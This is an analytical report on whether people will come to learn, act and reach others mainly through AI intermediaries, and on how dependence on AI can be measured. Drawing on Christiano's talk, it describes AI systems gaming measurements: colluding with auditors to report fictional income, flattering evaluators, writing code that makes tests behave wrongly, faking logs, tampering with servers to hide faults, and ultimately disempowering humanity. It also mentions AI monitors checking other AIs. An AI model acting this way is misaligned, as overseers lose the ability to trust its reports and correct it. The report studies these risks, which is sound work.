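# Whether people will come to deal with the world mainly through AI

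## What the claim says and how dependence can be measured

An AI intermediary is an AI system that people go through to learn, do or reach something. Examples include a chatbot that summarises the news and a shopping agent that chooses and buys a washing machine. The newest intermediaries run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and reply in ordinary language. People already consult them on decisions about health, education and private life, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025). Anthropic expects more and more of human epistemology (how people come to know things) to run through AIs, according to *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's AI models should behave.

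The claim is that, in the long run, AI will become the main way people deal with the world if machines come to do most of what happens in it and people cannot understand it without AI. The AI safety researcher Christiano (2023) describes roughly this kind of future in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, where people who still act in the important domains rely on AI systems to tell them what is going on.

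In a machine-populated world, AI systems carry out most economic, technical and informational activity, much of it with one another. The claim is that nobody could make sense of such a world unaided, so AI would become the primary channel, meaning the route through which most of a person's consequential knowledge, action or contact passes. This claim is conditional, so someone can accept it while doubting that a machine-populated world will ever arrive. Someone who expects that world can also reject the claim, because people have options other than asking a machine to explain what they can't understand. They can ignore it, as most people ignore how electricity reaches their house, or pass laws that keep it simple.

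### Three kinds of access

A tenant who asks a chatbot whether her landlord may raise the rent in the first year of her lease is learning about the world through AI. If she then tells an AI agent to dispute the increase, and it writes the letters and files the complaint without asking her again, she is acting through AI. This is delegation, which means letting an AI system choose and carry out actions on a person's behalf. If she uses an AI translator to ask the family upstairs, who don't speak her language, whether they also got a letter about a rent increase, she is reaching other people through AI.

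People may come to depend on AI for one of these kinds of access but not another. The tenant may never again read a lease unaided and still phone her sister directly every Sunday. Contact with people is also harder to measure, because an AI system can replace the other person as well as connect to them. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot instead of friends isn't reaching those friends through AI, so counting such conversations as AI-mediated contact would confuse replacing people with connecting to them.

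"Primary" has to be judged separately for learning, acting and contact. For learning, the measure could be the share of the facts a person acted on in a month that reached them through an AI's answer or summary. For acting, it could be the share of decisions in which an AI made the choice or drew up the shortlist, and the share of payments, bookings and filings that an AI agent completed. For contact, it could be the share of messages that an AI wrote, translated or selected. More than half is a natural threshold for "primary", though any threshold is a convention.

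The choice of unit matters more than the choice of threshold. Suppose a household places 50 orders in a month. Its AI agent places 45 of them, all for groceries and printer ink, and the family places the rest, including one for a car. The agent handles 90% of the transactions but perhaps a twentieth of the money, so the household buys mainly through AI if we count transactions but not if we count money. The word "consequential" in the definition suggests counting money.

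AI may also mediate without the person ever seeing it, as when a newspaper reader learns of a court case from a reporter who had a chatbot read the filings. If that counts, nearly everything becomes AI-mediated as soon as reporters, shops and banks use AI at work, and the claim comes true without anybody changing their habits. A stricter count of only the systems a person deals with directly suits the claim better.

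### Reliance, overreliance and dependence

Reliance is the behaviour of using an intermediary for a task, whether or not one could do the task without it. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish it from trust, which is a state of mind. A hurried clerk, for example, may rely on a system he distrusts because it saves him an hour.

In laboratory experiments, people usually answer a question, see the AI's advice and then answer again. The "switch fraction" is how often they drop their own answer for the AI's. The "weight of advice" is how far they move a numerical estimate toward the AI's, as a share of the gap between the two. Someone who guesses 100, is told 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5. Both measures require an initial answer and a distinct moment when the advice arrives. Ibrahim and colleagues object that a long conversation with a chatbot often has neither. The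 influence builds up over many turns, and people accept one sentence of a reply and reject the next.

Overreliance here means accepting an intermediary's output when it is wrong and the person could have found that out. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines it more broadly as accepting wrong advice, and contrasts it with under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. If nobody could check the world unaided, accepting a wrong answer would not be careless, so overreliance by the narrower definition could fall while people's exposure to error grew.

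Dependence on AI for emotional support can't be measured by whether people accept wrong answers, because emotional support has no wrong answer to accept. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companions, instead examines transcripts for use that has become compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing. Of the three, exclusive use is the most relevant to people's access to other people.

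Dependence here means how much worse a person does at a task once the intermediary is gone, though researchers also use the word in other ways. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) surveyed 119 software practitioners. They treat dependence as building a tool into one's routine because it is useful, and distinguish it from addiction, meaning compulsive use despite harm. Most respondents described this functional kind of dependence. Some went to the AI before the documentation or a colleague, but still checked its output. That is close to plain reliance, and since nobody took the tool away, the survey doesn't show how they would do without it. The young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) included constant use, efficiency and delegation in their idea of dependence, along with a feeling that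 their own abilities were deteriorating.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real conversations with AI systems, does not count long, intensive or wide-ranging use as dependency while the user still functions independently and has other resources. That is the right approach to defining dependence for this report's question. But usage varies. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and found that writers used the same word for different problems. Their own heading "overreliance and unsafe use" covers misplaced trust, emotional dependence and weakened social ties.

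### Dependence as a difference

Let A be how well a person does a task with the AI, and U how well the same person does it without. Dependence is the gap between them:

D = A − U

The figures below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 100, and each row starts from the one above.

| What changes | A | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet: the assistant adds nothing | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| A better assistant arrives | 80 | 60 | 20 |
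| The person loses practice | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Others rebuild the world for machines | 80 | 20 | 60 |

When the better assistant arrives, D rises from 0 to 20, but nobody has lost anything. If the assistant disappears, the person returns to 60, where she started. Much of the dependence that worries people may be harmless in this way, which is a reason to report A and U separately rather than D alone.

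Lost practice is different, because U itself falls. It often begins with cognitive offloading, the handing of remembering, calculating or judging to an outside aid. A shopping list is offloading and does little damage. Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice after an aid takes the task over. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, have written this process down as an equation. With H for human ability and d for the share of the work that goes to the AI, ability changes at the rate

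dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − d) − βHd

The first part is learning, which happens at speed α and only on the share of tasks that people still do themselves. The second part is forgetting, at speed β, and it grows with delegation. The small number ε lets someone with no ability left start learning again, very slowly. If a person delegates everything, only forgetting remains. The fall from 60 to 50 then takes about nine weeks at the β that Park and colleagues fitted to doctors performing colonoscopies, but about seven and a half years at the β they fitted to airline pilots. They got each rate from a single reported decline, so these times are rough orders of magnitude at best, but they differ enough to show that people don't always lose skills to machines at the same speed.

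A better assistant can also lead people to practice less. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which people delegate more when assisted work appears to go better than their own, and their skill decays as they delegate. The rise from 60 to 80 would then start the fall from 60 to 50.

In the last row of the table, the person has forgotten nothing more, but the tasks around her have changed. The conditional claim is about this change in the world. For example, a driver may be as good at paying with coins as ever, but that doesn't help him once the car park has removed its coin machine. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) forecasts the same thing at the scale of an economy, with firms needing still more AI just to keep up once AI-managed operations set the pace.

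In most experiments, researchers give people an AI assistant, take it away and compare the scores. They keep the exam or coding exercise the same so that the comparison is fair. This design can show how much a better assistant adds, and sometimes how much lost practice lowers scores, but it can't show the effect of changes in the world. Testing people without AI on both the tasks of ten years ago and today's would measure that effect. In the invented example, the person scores 50 on the old tasks and 20 on the new ones, and the 30-point difference comes from changes in the world, not in her.

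Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, also use the letter D, but for the ratio of the AI's performance alone to the performance of person and AI together. If the AI alone scores 75 in the example, their ratio is 75/80, or about 0.94, in each of the last three rows, even though U drops from 60 to 20. The ratio measures how much of the joint result the AI could have produced alone, but not how well the person performs without the AI. Their "human cognitive drift rate" comes closer to measuring that. It is the change in unaided performance between two "AI-off" tests, divided by the time between them, so a fall from 60 to 50 over a year is a drift of −10 a year. So far, Di Santi and Florida have tried these measures only in a computer simulation.

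Measuring U requires deciding what "without the AI" allows. A person with reference books, a knowledgeable colleague and an open bank branch will score higher than the same person without them. The sensible rule is to allow whatever fallbacks really exist. The score also depends on how long the person has been without the AI. Someone may do badly on the first morning and be nearly back to normal after three months, or may not recover at all.

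A large D does not prove harm. Anthropic compares healthy dependence on AI to relying on a good doctor or an encyclopedia that one cannot check line by line, provided that people's trust matches how reliable the source is. D can also be negative. Someone who would score 60 alone but follows enough bad advice to score 55 has a D of −5, and is relying on AI far too much without being dependent on it.

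### The order could be reversed

The conditional puts the unintelligible world first and the turn to AI second, but reliance on AI could easily come first and make the world unintelligible. In the second row of the table, the person can still manage at 60, but the assistant gets her to 80 with less effort, so she uses it for everything. AI is now her primary channel, even though the world is as intelligible as before. If enough people do the same, shops and public offices have less reason to maintain forms, shelves and counters for human visitors, and U starts to fall.

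Expectations alone could lower U, even when A has barely moved. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop paying to develop skills that they expect machines to take over.

The right response depends on whether convenience or unintelligibility comes first. If convenience comes first, the older routes still work for a long period, and people could keep them open at modest cost. If unintelligibility comes first, keeping a staffed counter open helps little, because the clerk does not understand the system either.

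### What would count as evidence

No machine-populated world exists to examine, so the evidence has to come from single domains that machines have largely taken over. Such a domain supports the claim if people who kept up their skills do much worse unaided on today's tasks than on the old ones, and if the share of their dealings that runs through AI passed one half after that gap appeared. The evidence would be stronger if this were true of professionals as well as beginners. If the share passed one half while people could still do current tasks well unaided, convenience explains the change, and people came to deal with the domain mainly through AI without it having become too hard for them to handle alone.

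The claim would be weaker if machines did nearly everything in a domain while people managed with a plain display, a few rules and an occasional human specialist. It would also be weaker if people coped within weeks of an outage. The practical test in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is whether delegation remains "reversible in practice", whatever formal right people have to withdraw it. Spare systems, retained expertise and rehearsed procedures for switching over make it more likely that delegation can be reversed, and an investigator can check whether an organisation has them.

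Figures on how many people use AI, and how often, are evidence only about reliance. A tenfold rise in use is compatible with a D of either 20 or 60.

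## The argument that a world run by machines cannot be understood without AI

Christiano gives a reason to think that people couldn't follow a machine-populated world by themselves, in the opening minutes of his 2023 talk. The talk is about how AI systems with the wrong goals might take control away from people, and he describes a complicated, automated world because that is where he sets the story. Beyond expecting people there to rely on AI systems, he says little about how they would deal with such a world. Getting from his description to the conditional claim takes one more step, which comes last in this list:

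1. AI systems do most of the work in the domains that matter most.
2. They know more about those domains than people do, they work faster, and there are a great many of them.
3. AI systems also fit new AI systems into new jobs, so nobody has to understand a job in order to automate it.
4. People choose among AI systems by their results, because they can no longer judge the reasons.
5. AI systems do most of the checking of other AI systems.
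6. So no person understands what is happening in these domains.
7. So people learn about the world, act in it and reach one another mainly through AI.

Christiano argues for everything except the last line, and the last line is where the argument has most trouble.

### How people stop understanding

In the world Christiano describes, AI systems design and run factories, warehouses and data centres. They handle complicated lawsuits, write most code, make most trades and would fight any war. He gives no date, but points out that activity which doubles every year soon grows from billions of dollars to trillions. That thousandfold rise takes about ten doublings, or ten years.

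These systems would have seen far more data about their own domain than any person could. A team of engineers could still work out what one unfamiliar system does, given a year to study it, but they couldn't do this for a million systems that are replaced by new ones every month.

People also learn about a domain by automating it. An engineer who brings AI into a warehouse today has to find out which goods break and when the lorries come, so the firm ends up with someone who knows the warehouse. Christiano expects AI to take over this installation work too, so nobody would learn from it. When an audience member objected, he agreed that people would have a better chance of understanding AI systems if there were fewer of them and more human labour went into each. This concession matters because firms and regulators can influence both. A hospital could refuse to switch on any system that no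 member of staff can explain, though it would then install fewer systems, more slowly, than a hospital without that rule.

Once people can't judge an AI system's reasons, they do what it proposes and see what happens. Christiano compares this to selective breeding, where the breeder judges an animal by how well it does and not by how it makes decisions.

He has also imagined how judging by results might go in a factory. At first, engineers train the design system by rewarding layouts that look good to them. Later the layouts include robots whose movements nobody can explain, and the engineers can't tell whether a cheaper design sacrifices quality or robustness. They can still see whether the products sell, so they reward sales. Then the factory's AI colludes with the auditors, and a quarterly report shows income that never existed. The owners respond by penalising any report that a later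 audit corrects, auditing the auditors and installing more sensors. Each repair works but adds machinery that people can't understand. Eventually an inspector takes the factory apart and finds rooms full of components whose purpose she can't work out, even by following one along the supply chain. She has to ask another AI whether the factory makes household goods or weapons.

The factory is fictional, so it is not evidence that any of this will happen. But it shows how sensible people could end up in the inspector's position without ever deciding to give up understanding, just by fixing each problem as it came up.

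The inspector's reliance on a second AI is typical of the world Christiano describes. He expects AI systems to do most monitoring, including ordinary law enforcement, partly because decisions come too fast for people and partly because the parties to a conflict deliberately make things complicated. He doesn't regard this as bad in itself, and says that hopeful accounts of the future also have good AI keeping bad AI in check. But it means people have to trust the systems doing the checking.

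### What changes when the last expert leaves

The audience member pressed Christiano on why it should matter whether people understand. He answered that most people already don't understand most of what happens around them. Looking at an Amazon warehouse, he would know only that it somehow delivers things, and he would trust that somebody had made the decisions with goals he liked. Even a data centre, which he understands fairly well, seems to him a little like a living thing, because it recovers from damage and he knows roughly what it is for, but not quite how it recovered. He expects to feel this way about more and more of the world, and he doesn't think it inherently bad if only AI systems understand some things.

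The one difference he sees from today is that "there is no human who knows what's going on really". He then softened this, saying that at least most of those who make the decisions and know the details would not be human. If even 50 people understand the warehouse, a court can call one of them as a witness and a college can hire another to teach. Under his first version, in which nobody understands it, both have to ask a machine.

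Philosophers have long studied the human version of this situation. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, starts from things he believes without having the evidence, for example that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He could look into any one of them, but life is too short to look into them all. His account of why such beliefs can still be rational uses two people, an expert A and a layperson B, and some proposition p. B can rationally believe p if

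B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p.

A layperson's reasons for believing an expert's claim are about the expert, such as the expert's training and the inquiry the expert carried out. They are not evidence for the claim itself. The layperson may be unable to conduct that inquiry, judge its quality or even follow it. Hardwig argues that the layperson should usually defer anyway, because laypeople who insist on thinking for themselves will end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. This supports Christiano's answer about the warehouse, since it means that people can have reasonable beliefs about things they don't understand.

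Hardwig adds, however, that although B may trust C's word about A, and C may trust someone else's, the chain has to end with somebody who has the evidence.

His main example is already close to a case in which no human understands the result. In 1983, 99 physicists submitted a paper on charmed particles, a short-lived kind of matter. About 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. The team then went through more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 events to find the 47 relevant ones. Many of the 99 would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. All were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result required it, and most theorists couldn't have run the experiment.

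Hardwig sets out the general pattern like this, with letters for people and for the facts they know:

- A knows m, and B knows n.
- C knows that A knows m, and that if m is true then o is true.
- D knows that B knows n and that C knows o, and that n and o together imply p.
- E knows that D knows p.

Nobody in this case has all the evidence for the claim p. Hardwig suggests that either E can know p secondhand, without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding p, or the community knows p but no single member does.

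No individual understood the whole of the physics experiment, so the difference between now and later isn't simply that people understand things now and won't then. But each part of the experiment had a person who understood it, and the team met to argue about the methods and the draft. In Christiano's world, A, B, C and D could all be AI systems, with E the only human. Hardwig wrote only about people, but his formula doesn't require the expert to be a person. If an AI system has carried out the inquiry and has the evidence, the chain can end with that system.

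People who choose AI systems by results alone may not know whether a system's answers rest on good reasons or whether it just has a good record. They then rely on it as they rely on a thermometer, which is trustworthy because people can compare it with other readings. This works for forecasts of next month's demand for pumps, which people can soon check against actual demand, but it works badly for predicting whether a new kind of dam will survive the worst flood in a century, because there are no results yet.

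Laypeople also have few ways of catching a bad expert. Hardwig says they can ask other experts or suspect the expert's motives. Bias matters less among specialists, because they can test one another's arguments and will find it. If the specialists are all AI systems, this protection depends on how different they are from one another. A reader of the newsletter by Caulfield, who writes about how people judge information online, points out that there are only a few leading AI systems and that they are much alike, as if everybody had hired the same research assistant. If two advisers are each wrong one time in ten and their errors are independent, both are wrong about one time in a hundred. If they always make the same mistakes, both are wrong one time in ten and the second opinion is worthless. The reader gives no measurement of where real systems fall between these extremes.

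### Most people were already using intermediaries

The argument can also make people's present dealings with the world seem more direct than they are. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) class the models behind chatbots with writing, print and internet search, which let people use what others have found out, and with markets and bureaucracies, which reorganise information so that huge numbers of people can coordinate. They object to treating the models as intelligent agents. In their view, a person who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is in a technically mediated relationship with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters went into the training data.

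On this view, a chatbot is the latest of many things people have put between themselves and the world, and societies have some practice at coping with them. Farrell and colleagues list editors, peer review and libel law for print, and deposit insurance and securities regulators for markets. They add that people inside and outside the industries had to work for these safeguards over a long time, and that some were more effective than others.

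The comparison with print is relevant to how people learn about the world, but much less to how complicated the world becomes, because printing presses did not run the factories that newspapers described. Farrell and colleagues allow that future AI systems might be more like agents, but call this a separate debate. Christiano's argument belongs to that debate because it concerns systems that run things.

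For learning, though, the point about earlier intermediaries is strong. According to the Reuters Institute's *The information ecosystem is being redrawn by AI*, AI helps people understand information they can already get. Millions of people can get a public health study or a city budget, but very few can do much with either. A woman who wants to know whether the city will close her library could read a 400-page budget, but she used to read the local paper or ask a neighbour instead, and now she asks a chatbot. She has replaced one intermediary with another and lost no direct access that she ever used.

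This makes it more plausible that AI will become the primary channel, because AI only has to replace other channels, not people's own investigations. It also makes the change less dramatic. The library example doesn't depend on a world run by machines, since people wrote the budget.

Replacing one intermediary with another can still do harm. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* (Williams 2026) stresses that citizens rely in practice on intermediaries for trustworthy information, and that philosophers of science have paid more attention to how experts produce knowledge than to how it reaches the public. The local reporter had a name and an editor, and a rival paper could contradict her. Whether a chatbot offers anything comparable depends on how its makers design it. In *The Atlantic*, Mike Caulfield proposes the rule "no answers from nowhere", under which a chatbot would pass on the world's information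 and not judge what is true. He compares this to giving a driver a map instead of turn-by-turn directions. Both get the driver to the address, but only the map teaches him anything about the town. A chatbot built like a map might leave people better able to manage without it, so they could use AI for nearly everything and still depend on it little.

### Lifts, prices and grain grades

Even if nobody understands the automated factories, it doesn't follow that people will deal with them through AI. People use lifts without knowing how they work. They just press a button, because an inspector has checked the brakes, the building's owner is liable if they fail, and a technician comes when the doors jam. Someone who buys a pump from an automated factory could likewise get by knowing only the price, whether the pump meets the standard for drinking water, and whom to sue if it doesn't.

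Prices are a better example than the lift, because lift engineers do understand lifts. Farrell and colleagues borrow the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that a price compresses a great deal of detail about production into a single number, which is all that buyers and sellers need. When a copper mine floods, the price of copper rises, and a plumber on another continent switches to plastic pipe without ever hearing of the mine. This works even though no one has ever understood the whole copper market.

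Courts can also hold owners liable for machines that nobody understands. Under strict liability, an owner pays for the harm his machine does even if he was not at fault. A court has to establish what harm the machine did and who owned it, but not why the machine behaved as it did. An owner who expects to pay has a reason to keep the machine away from people or to buy a simpler one.

People can even depend on machines for their lives without dealing with the world through them. At Christiano's talk, an audience member suggested that a large part of humanity would die if the power grid went down today, and mentioned PID controllers, the simple feedback devices that hold boilers and motors at a set level. Christiano thought such cases plausible. But people don't learn about the world from PID controllers or rely on them for decisions such as choosing a school. Similarly, if AI ran the whole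 electricity grid and a household saw only a socket and a bill, the household would depend heavily on AI but would use electricity just as it does now.

Simple interfaces do fail, and the failures show where understanding is needed. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, retell a case from nineteenth-century Chicago. Merchants needed standard grades to trade grain nationally, so that a buyer could order good wheat without inspecting it. The system worked well for buyers, but the owners of the grain elevators, who bought from farmers, found they could mix poor grain with just enough good grain to reach a more valuable grade. The farmers believed the elevator owners were robbing them, but they had trouble organising against it because the grades looked like a technical matter and the trick was hard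 to explain.

The buyers could manage with the grade alone, but the farmers needed somebody who knew what went on inside the elevator. People can use an interface they don't understand as long as it works well for them, but they need to understand it when it doesn't, or when they suspect that it doesn't.

Sometimes nobody notices a problem until it is too late. Farrell and colleagues describe how central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to housing, where instability was building up before the crisis of 2008. The bankers were experts using their own interface, but a simple display leaves something out by design, and its readers can't tell from the display what is missing.

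### When AI runs the interfaces as well

AI could take over these simple arrangements too. Trading between AI systems may set the price of the pump. An AI may write the drinking-water standard, and another may test the pump against it. The buyer's lawyer may work from an AI's summary of the evidence, and the pump company's chief executive may be able to talk about her factories only because an AI writes her talking points. A customer who distrusts the label and asks a human expert would then hear the expert repeat an AI's account.

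Christiano gives a reason other than complexity to worry that people may not understand a world run by machines. An AI system trained on measured results can do well by producing good results or by interfering with the measurements. It might flatter the people who evaluate it, write code that makes their tests behave wrongly, or create false logs to hide its errors. It might also tamper with a server so that an engineer who connects remotely to investigate sees nothing amiss. In the most extreme case, AI systems would together disempower humanity, so that nobody could go back and correct the measurements. When people catch and penalise one of the smaller tricks, the system may learn to behave well or may learn not to get caught, and Christiano says it is unclear which. Adding more measurements, such as dials on a factory wall, therefore doesn't settle whether the measurements are right.

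This is a serious point about safety, but it gives less support to the claim that AI becomes the primary channel. The stricter count includes only the systems a person deals with directly. By that count, a woman who reads a price tag is not dealing with AI, even if AI systems set the price. A client who consults a human lawyer is not dealing with AI either, although the lawyer is. So AI could run every interface in the economy, and most people might still deal with buttons, labels and human advisers. They would not be asking an AI to explain the world to them, though their position could be quite dangerous, because nobody would be able to tell when a label was wrong.

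Farrell and Shalizi doubt that AI will take over the institutions behind the labels. They consider the proposal that a single advanced AI system could replace the officials in a bureaucracy and carry out the leaders' wishes without distortion. They object that officials at every level also have to choose between goals that have no common measure. In the 1930s, officials at the Work Projects Administration, an American agency that gave jobs to the unemployed, had to balance stimulating the economy against getting help to people at once. There is no formula for how much of one goal to give up for the other. An AI system can produce an answer, but there is no general way to measure whether the answer was good, and so no way to train the system to give better ones.

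Their second doubt is about the information leaders receive. Chinese leaders have judged provincial officials by figures such as economic growth, and the officials have learned to manipulate those figures. If the leaders switch to reports written by language models, Farrell and Shalizi expect the officials to manipulate whatever the models read. They don't claim to know who would gain from this.

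These are good reasons to expect that handing public offices to AI would go badly, but weaker reasons to expect that it won't happen. Governments adopt things that work badly, and Farrell and Shalizi themselves report that a senior Pentagon official wants staff to use AI agents to check proposals against the national defence strategy. An agency can also keep its human officials and let them rely on AI for everything except signing the decisions. Farrell and Shalizi's argument makes it likely that people will still have to weigh goals against each other, but not that they will understand what they are weighing.

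### What else has to be true

Christiano's premises imply a world that no person understands. The argument needs several more premises to conclude that people would deal with that world mainly through AI.

The argument holds only if the complexity reaches the things people make decisions about. A tenant may never need to know what happens in an automated factory, just as most people now never set foot in a refinery. She would need AI to understand her lease only if the lease itself became too complex, for example because landlords' AI systems began writing 300-page contracts with terms that vary by the hour. Lawmakers could prevent that by requiring a standard two-page lease, which she could read without AI.

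The argument also requires that prices, labels and grades be insufficient for a large share of consequential decisions. They work best where many people want the same thing and can soon tell whether they got it. A patient choosing between two treatments needs somebody to ask, because she wants to know how each would affect her and may not find out for years whether she chose well. The argument is stronger if more of life's decisions resemble hers rather than the purchase of a pump.

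The argument also requires that the patient ask AI rather than a human specialist. A doctor who uses AI might serve her just as well, and she would then still be dealing with a person. She would skip the doctor only if AI were sufficiently cheaper, quicker or better. That is quite possible, but it has little to do with whether people can understand the world. Patients might skip doctors for convenience even if doctors still understood medicine perfectly well.

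AI can be the main way people learn about the world only if the world is too hard for them to understand alone but still easy enough for an AI to explain. In an earlier interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Christiano imagined an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with an inscrutable argument about physics. The person in charge can approve the design and see whether it turns out well, or she can refuse because she doesn't understand it and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could have done. She learns no physics either way. If the world becomes too hard for AI to explain, people may go on acting through AI, but they will learn only what they can see of the results, which they could have seen without it.

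The accelerator example also raises the question of why she can't simply refuse. A community could decide to use only machines that its members can follow, accept being poorer, and let the rest of the world use accelerators. In the same interview Christiano said that competitive pressure is in some sense the only reason AI safety is a problem. If people's property were completely secure, he argued, they could keep their land and develop technology slowly, but as it is, whoever develops it faster tends to end up with a larger share of everything. He then qualified this, guessing that perhaps a third of the problem would remain without any competition, because most people want nicer things next year. He was talking about the risk of building AI with the wrong goals, but the same pressures apply to the hospital that wants to understand its systems before switching them on. Its staff can keep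 their understanding if the hospital can move more slowly than its neighbour without losing patients and funding, but otherwise they probably can't.

The argument from complexity gives very little reason to expect that people will deal with each other through AI. However strange factories become, talking to a sister on the phone will be as easy as before. AI would have to come between people for some other reason, such as a need for filters because they can no longer tell which messages are meant to manipulate them.

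## How dependence on an AI intermediary could deepen, and who would control what people see

A person may start using an AI intermediary for convenience and later find it harder to manage without one. *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?* (Hu-Bolz and Stovold, 2025) suggests how this could happen. It describes a person who can either examine their surroundings, which takes effort, or ask a chatbot, which is easy but less likely to produce a good answer.

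They describe three stages, which a caretaker with a faulty boiler can illustrate. In the first, he goes down to the boiler room, reads the gauges and asks the chatbot only about what he doesn't recognise. In the second, he asks more and looks less, so he gets out of practice. Looking then takes more effort, which gives him a reason to ask again. By the third, he learns little from a trip to the basement, and he has learned to word his questions to get the best replies.

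Hu-Bolz and Stovold assume that the chatbot learns about the surroundings only through the person. If the caretaker gets worse at describing the boiler, the chatbot's answers may get worse too. He may not notice, because the chatbot has also adapted to him and its guesses sound more and more plausible. His performance with the AI (A) and without it (U) could then fall together, and the gap between them (D) would not reveal the decline. Their assumption suits an ordinary chatbot better than a machine-populated world, where the boiler would have sensors that send data directly to the AI.

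The paper turns the story into a game played over many rounds. The user's knowledge s, the quality of the machine m and the complexity of the environment e are each either 0 or 1. The user sends a prompt and gets a reply o. In simplified notation, the chance that the user has good knowledge of the task in the next round is

P(s′ = 1) = σ(w₀ + w₁s + w₂o + w₃e + w₄so)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability and the weights w set how much each thing matters. If every other term is zero, a good reply (o = 1) with a weight of 1 raises the chance from 50% to 73%. With a weight of 0.1, it raises the chance only to about 52%. Similar equations govern the machine, which changes in response to prompts, and the environment. A learning algorithm chooses the user's prompts by trial and error.

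Two measures show how closely the user and the machine are tied together. Mutual information is how much knowing the state of one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero for two unrelated coins and one bit for two fair coins that always land the same way. Transfer entropy measures how much the past of one helps to predict what the other does next, so it also has a direction.

When the machine strongly influenced the user and changed only slowly, mutual information stayed high, and Hu-Bolz and Stovold interpret the pair as acting like a single unit. Their parasite appeared when the machine's influence on the user had a weight of only 0.1 and the machine's next state depended mostly on its present one. In that case, information flowed from the user to the machine, and almost none flowed back.

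This result is an odd fit for the caretaker's story, because a user whom the machine barely affects isn't dependent on it, even if he may be giving information away for nothing. The equations also leave out the rising effort of checking, on which the caretaker's story depends. The only effort that lowers the user's payoff is reading the reply. So the simulation can't show whether the loop speeds up, slows down or stops. Huang and Vishnoi's model of delegation comes closer, because in it people who lose skill delegate more. Hu-Bolz and Stovold say that they have not yet calibrated their model with real data, and they plan studies with users. A useful study would measure how long people take to check an answer themselves, before and after several months of using a chatbot.

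### When people stop wanting to do without it

*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) proposes a theory of "autonomy surrender", in which people give up a little independence each time they use an AI system, without noticing. It predicts that in advanced cases people will experience their dependence as a preference and won't regret what they have lost, whereas the caretaker might.

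According to the theory, people can lose both attention and skill. Within an hour, a flood of AI output can use up the attention they have for making their own decisions, though a quiet period can restore it. Skill fades over weeks to years and comes back only with practice. The theory predicts that going back to unaided work becomes much harder past a "surrender threshold", where people lose confidence in their own judgment, can't tolerate uncertainty and put off switching away from the system.

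Margondai and colleagues know that this sounds like an old complaint. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, and later critics had similar worries about printing and calculators. They give three reasons why AI might be different. First, writing took over memory and calculators took over arithmetic, but AI can take over the judgment that those tools served. Second, many companies profit when people use their AI for longer, whereas nobody designed calculators to maximise use. Third, a personalised AI system builds a better model of its user while the user practises less. They concede that the third reason doesn't apply to a system that retains nothing about its users.

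They call the final state "preference inversion" and define it narrowly. A person must want to keep delegating, no longer be able to do the task to the required standard without help, and deny or play down the loss. A manager meets the definition if he can no longer write a fair assessment of his staff but insists that he could if he wanted to. An accountant who lets a spreadsheet add up her columns doesn't meet it, because she knows she would be slow by hand.

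Under this definition, satisfaction surveys are nearly useless as a test of dependence, because the accountant and the manager would both say they like their software. A researcher would have to ask people how well they expect to do without it, then take it away and see how they do. The definition also leaves out people who never had the skill. Someone who grew up asking AI to explain every contract has no such skill to lose, but she may depend on AI more than the manager does.

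If preference inversion is common, the alternatives to AI could disappear without anyone objecting, because people who don't feel a loss are unlikely to vote to keep funding staffed counters and paper forms.

Earlier research has established that people lose skills they stop using. But the surrender threshold and preference inversion are still untested, and Margondai and colleagues call their paper theoretical. They propose testing for the threshold by following matched groups with and without AI for a long time and regularly making everyone work unaided. There may be a threshold if performance holds up for a while and then drops sharply, but there is none if it falls in a straight line as delegation accumulates.

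Researchers would have to examine each person separately, because a group average can hide sudden drops. If ten people each dropped suddenly from 80 points to 40, one each month, the average would fall by a steady four points a month. A curved decline alone would not confirm the theory, because in Park and colleagues' equation, someone who delegates everything loses skill fastest at the beginning, with no threshold. A threshold would show up as a decline that starts slowly and then accelerates.

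Margondai and colleagues also accept that people relearn old skills faster than they first learned them. But people may not have time to relearn a skill before they need it. A pilot who needs two weeks of practice to fly well by hand again can't help passengers if he has to take over within two minutes.

### Why competition favours machines

A person who notices she is losing a skill can practise it, but Kulveit and colleagues write in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition leaves firms and governments less free to keep doing things the old way. They argue that people could permanently lose their influence over society even if AI improves only step by step and no AI system tries to seize power.

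Kulveit and colleagues begin by explaining why the economy, the state and culture serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy. Another, which they consider more important, is that institutions need people and so have to look after them. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending in the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century. If AI systems did most of the work, institutions would have less need to keep people educated, healthy or content.

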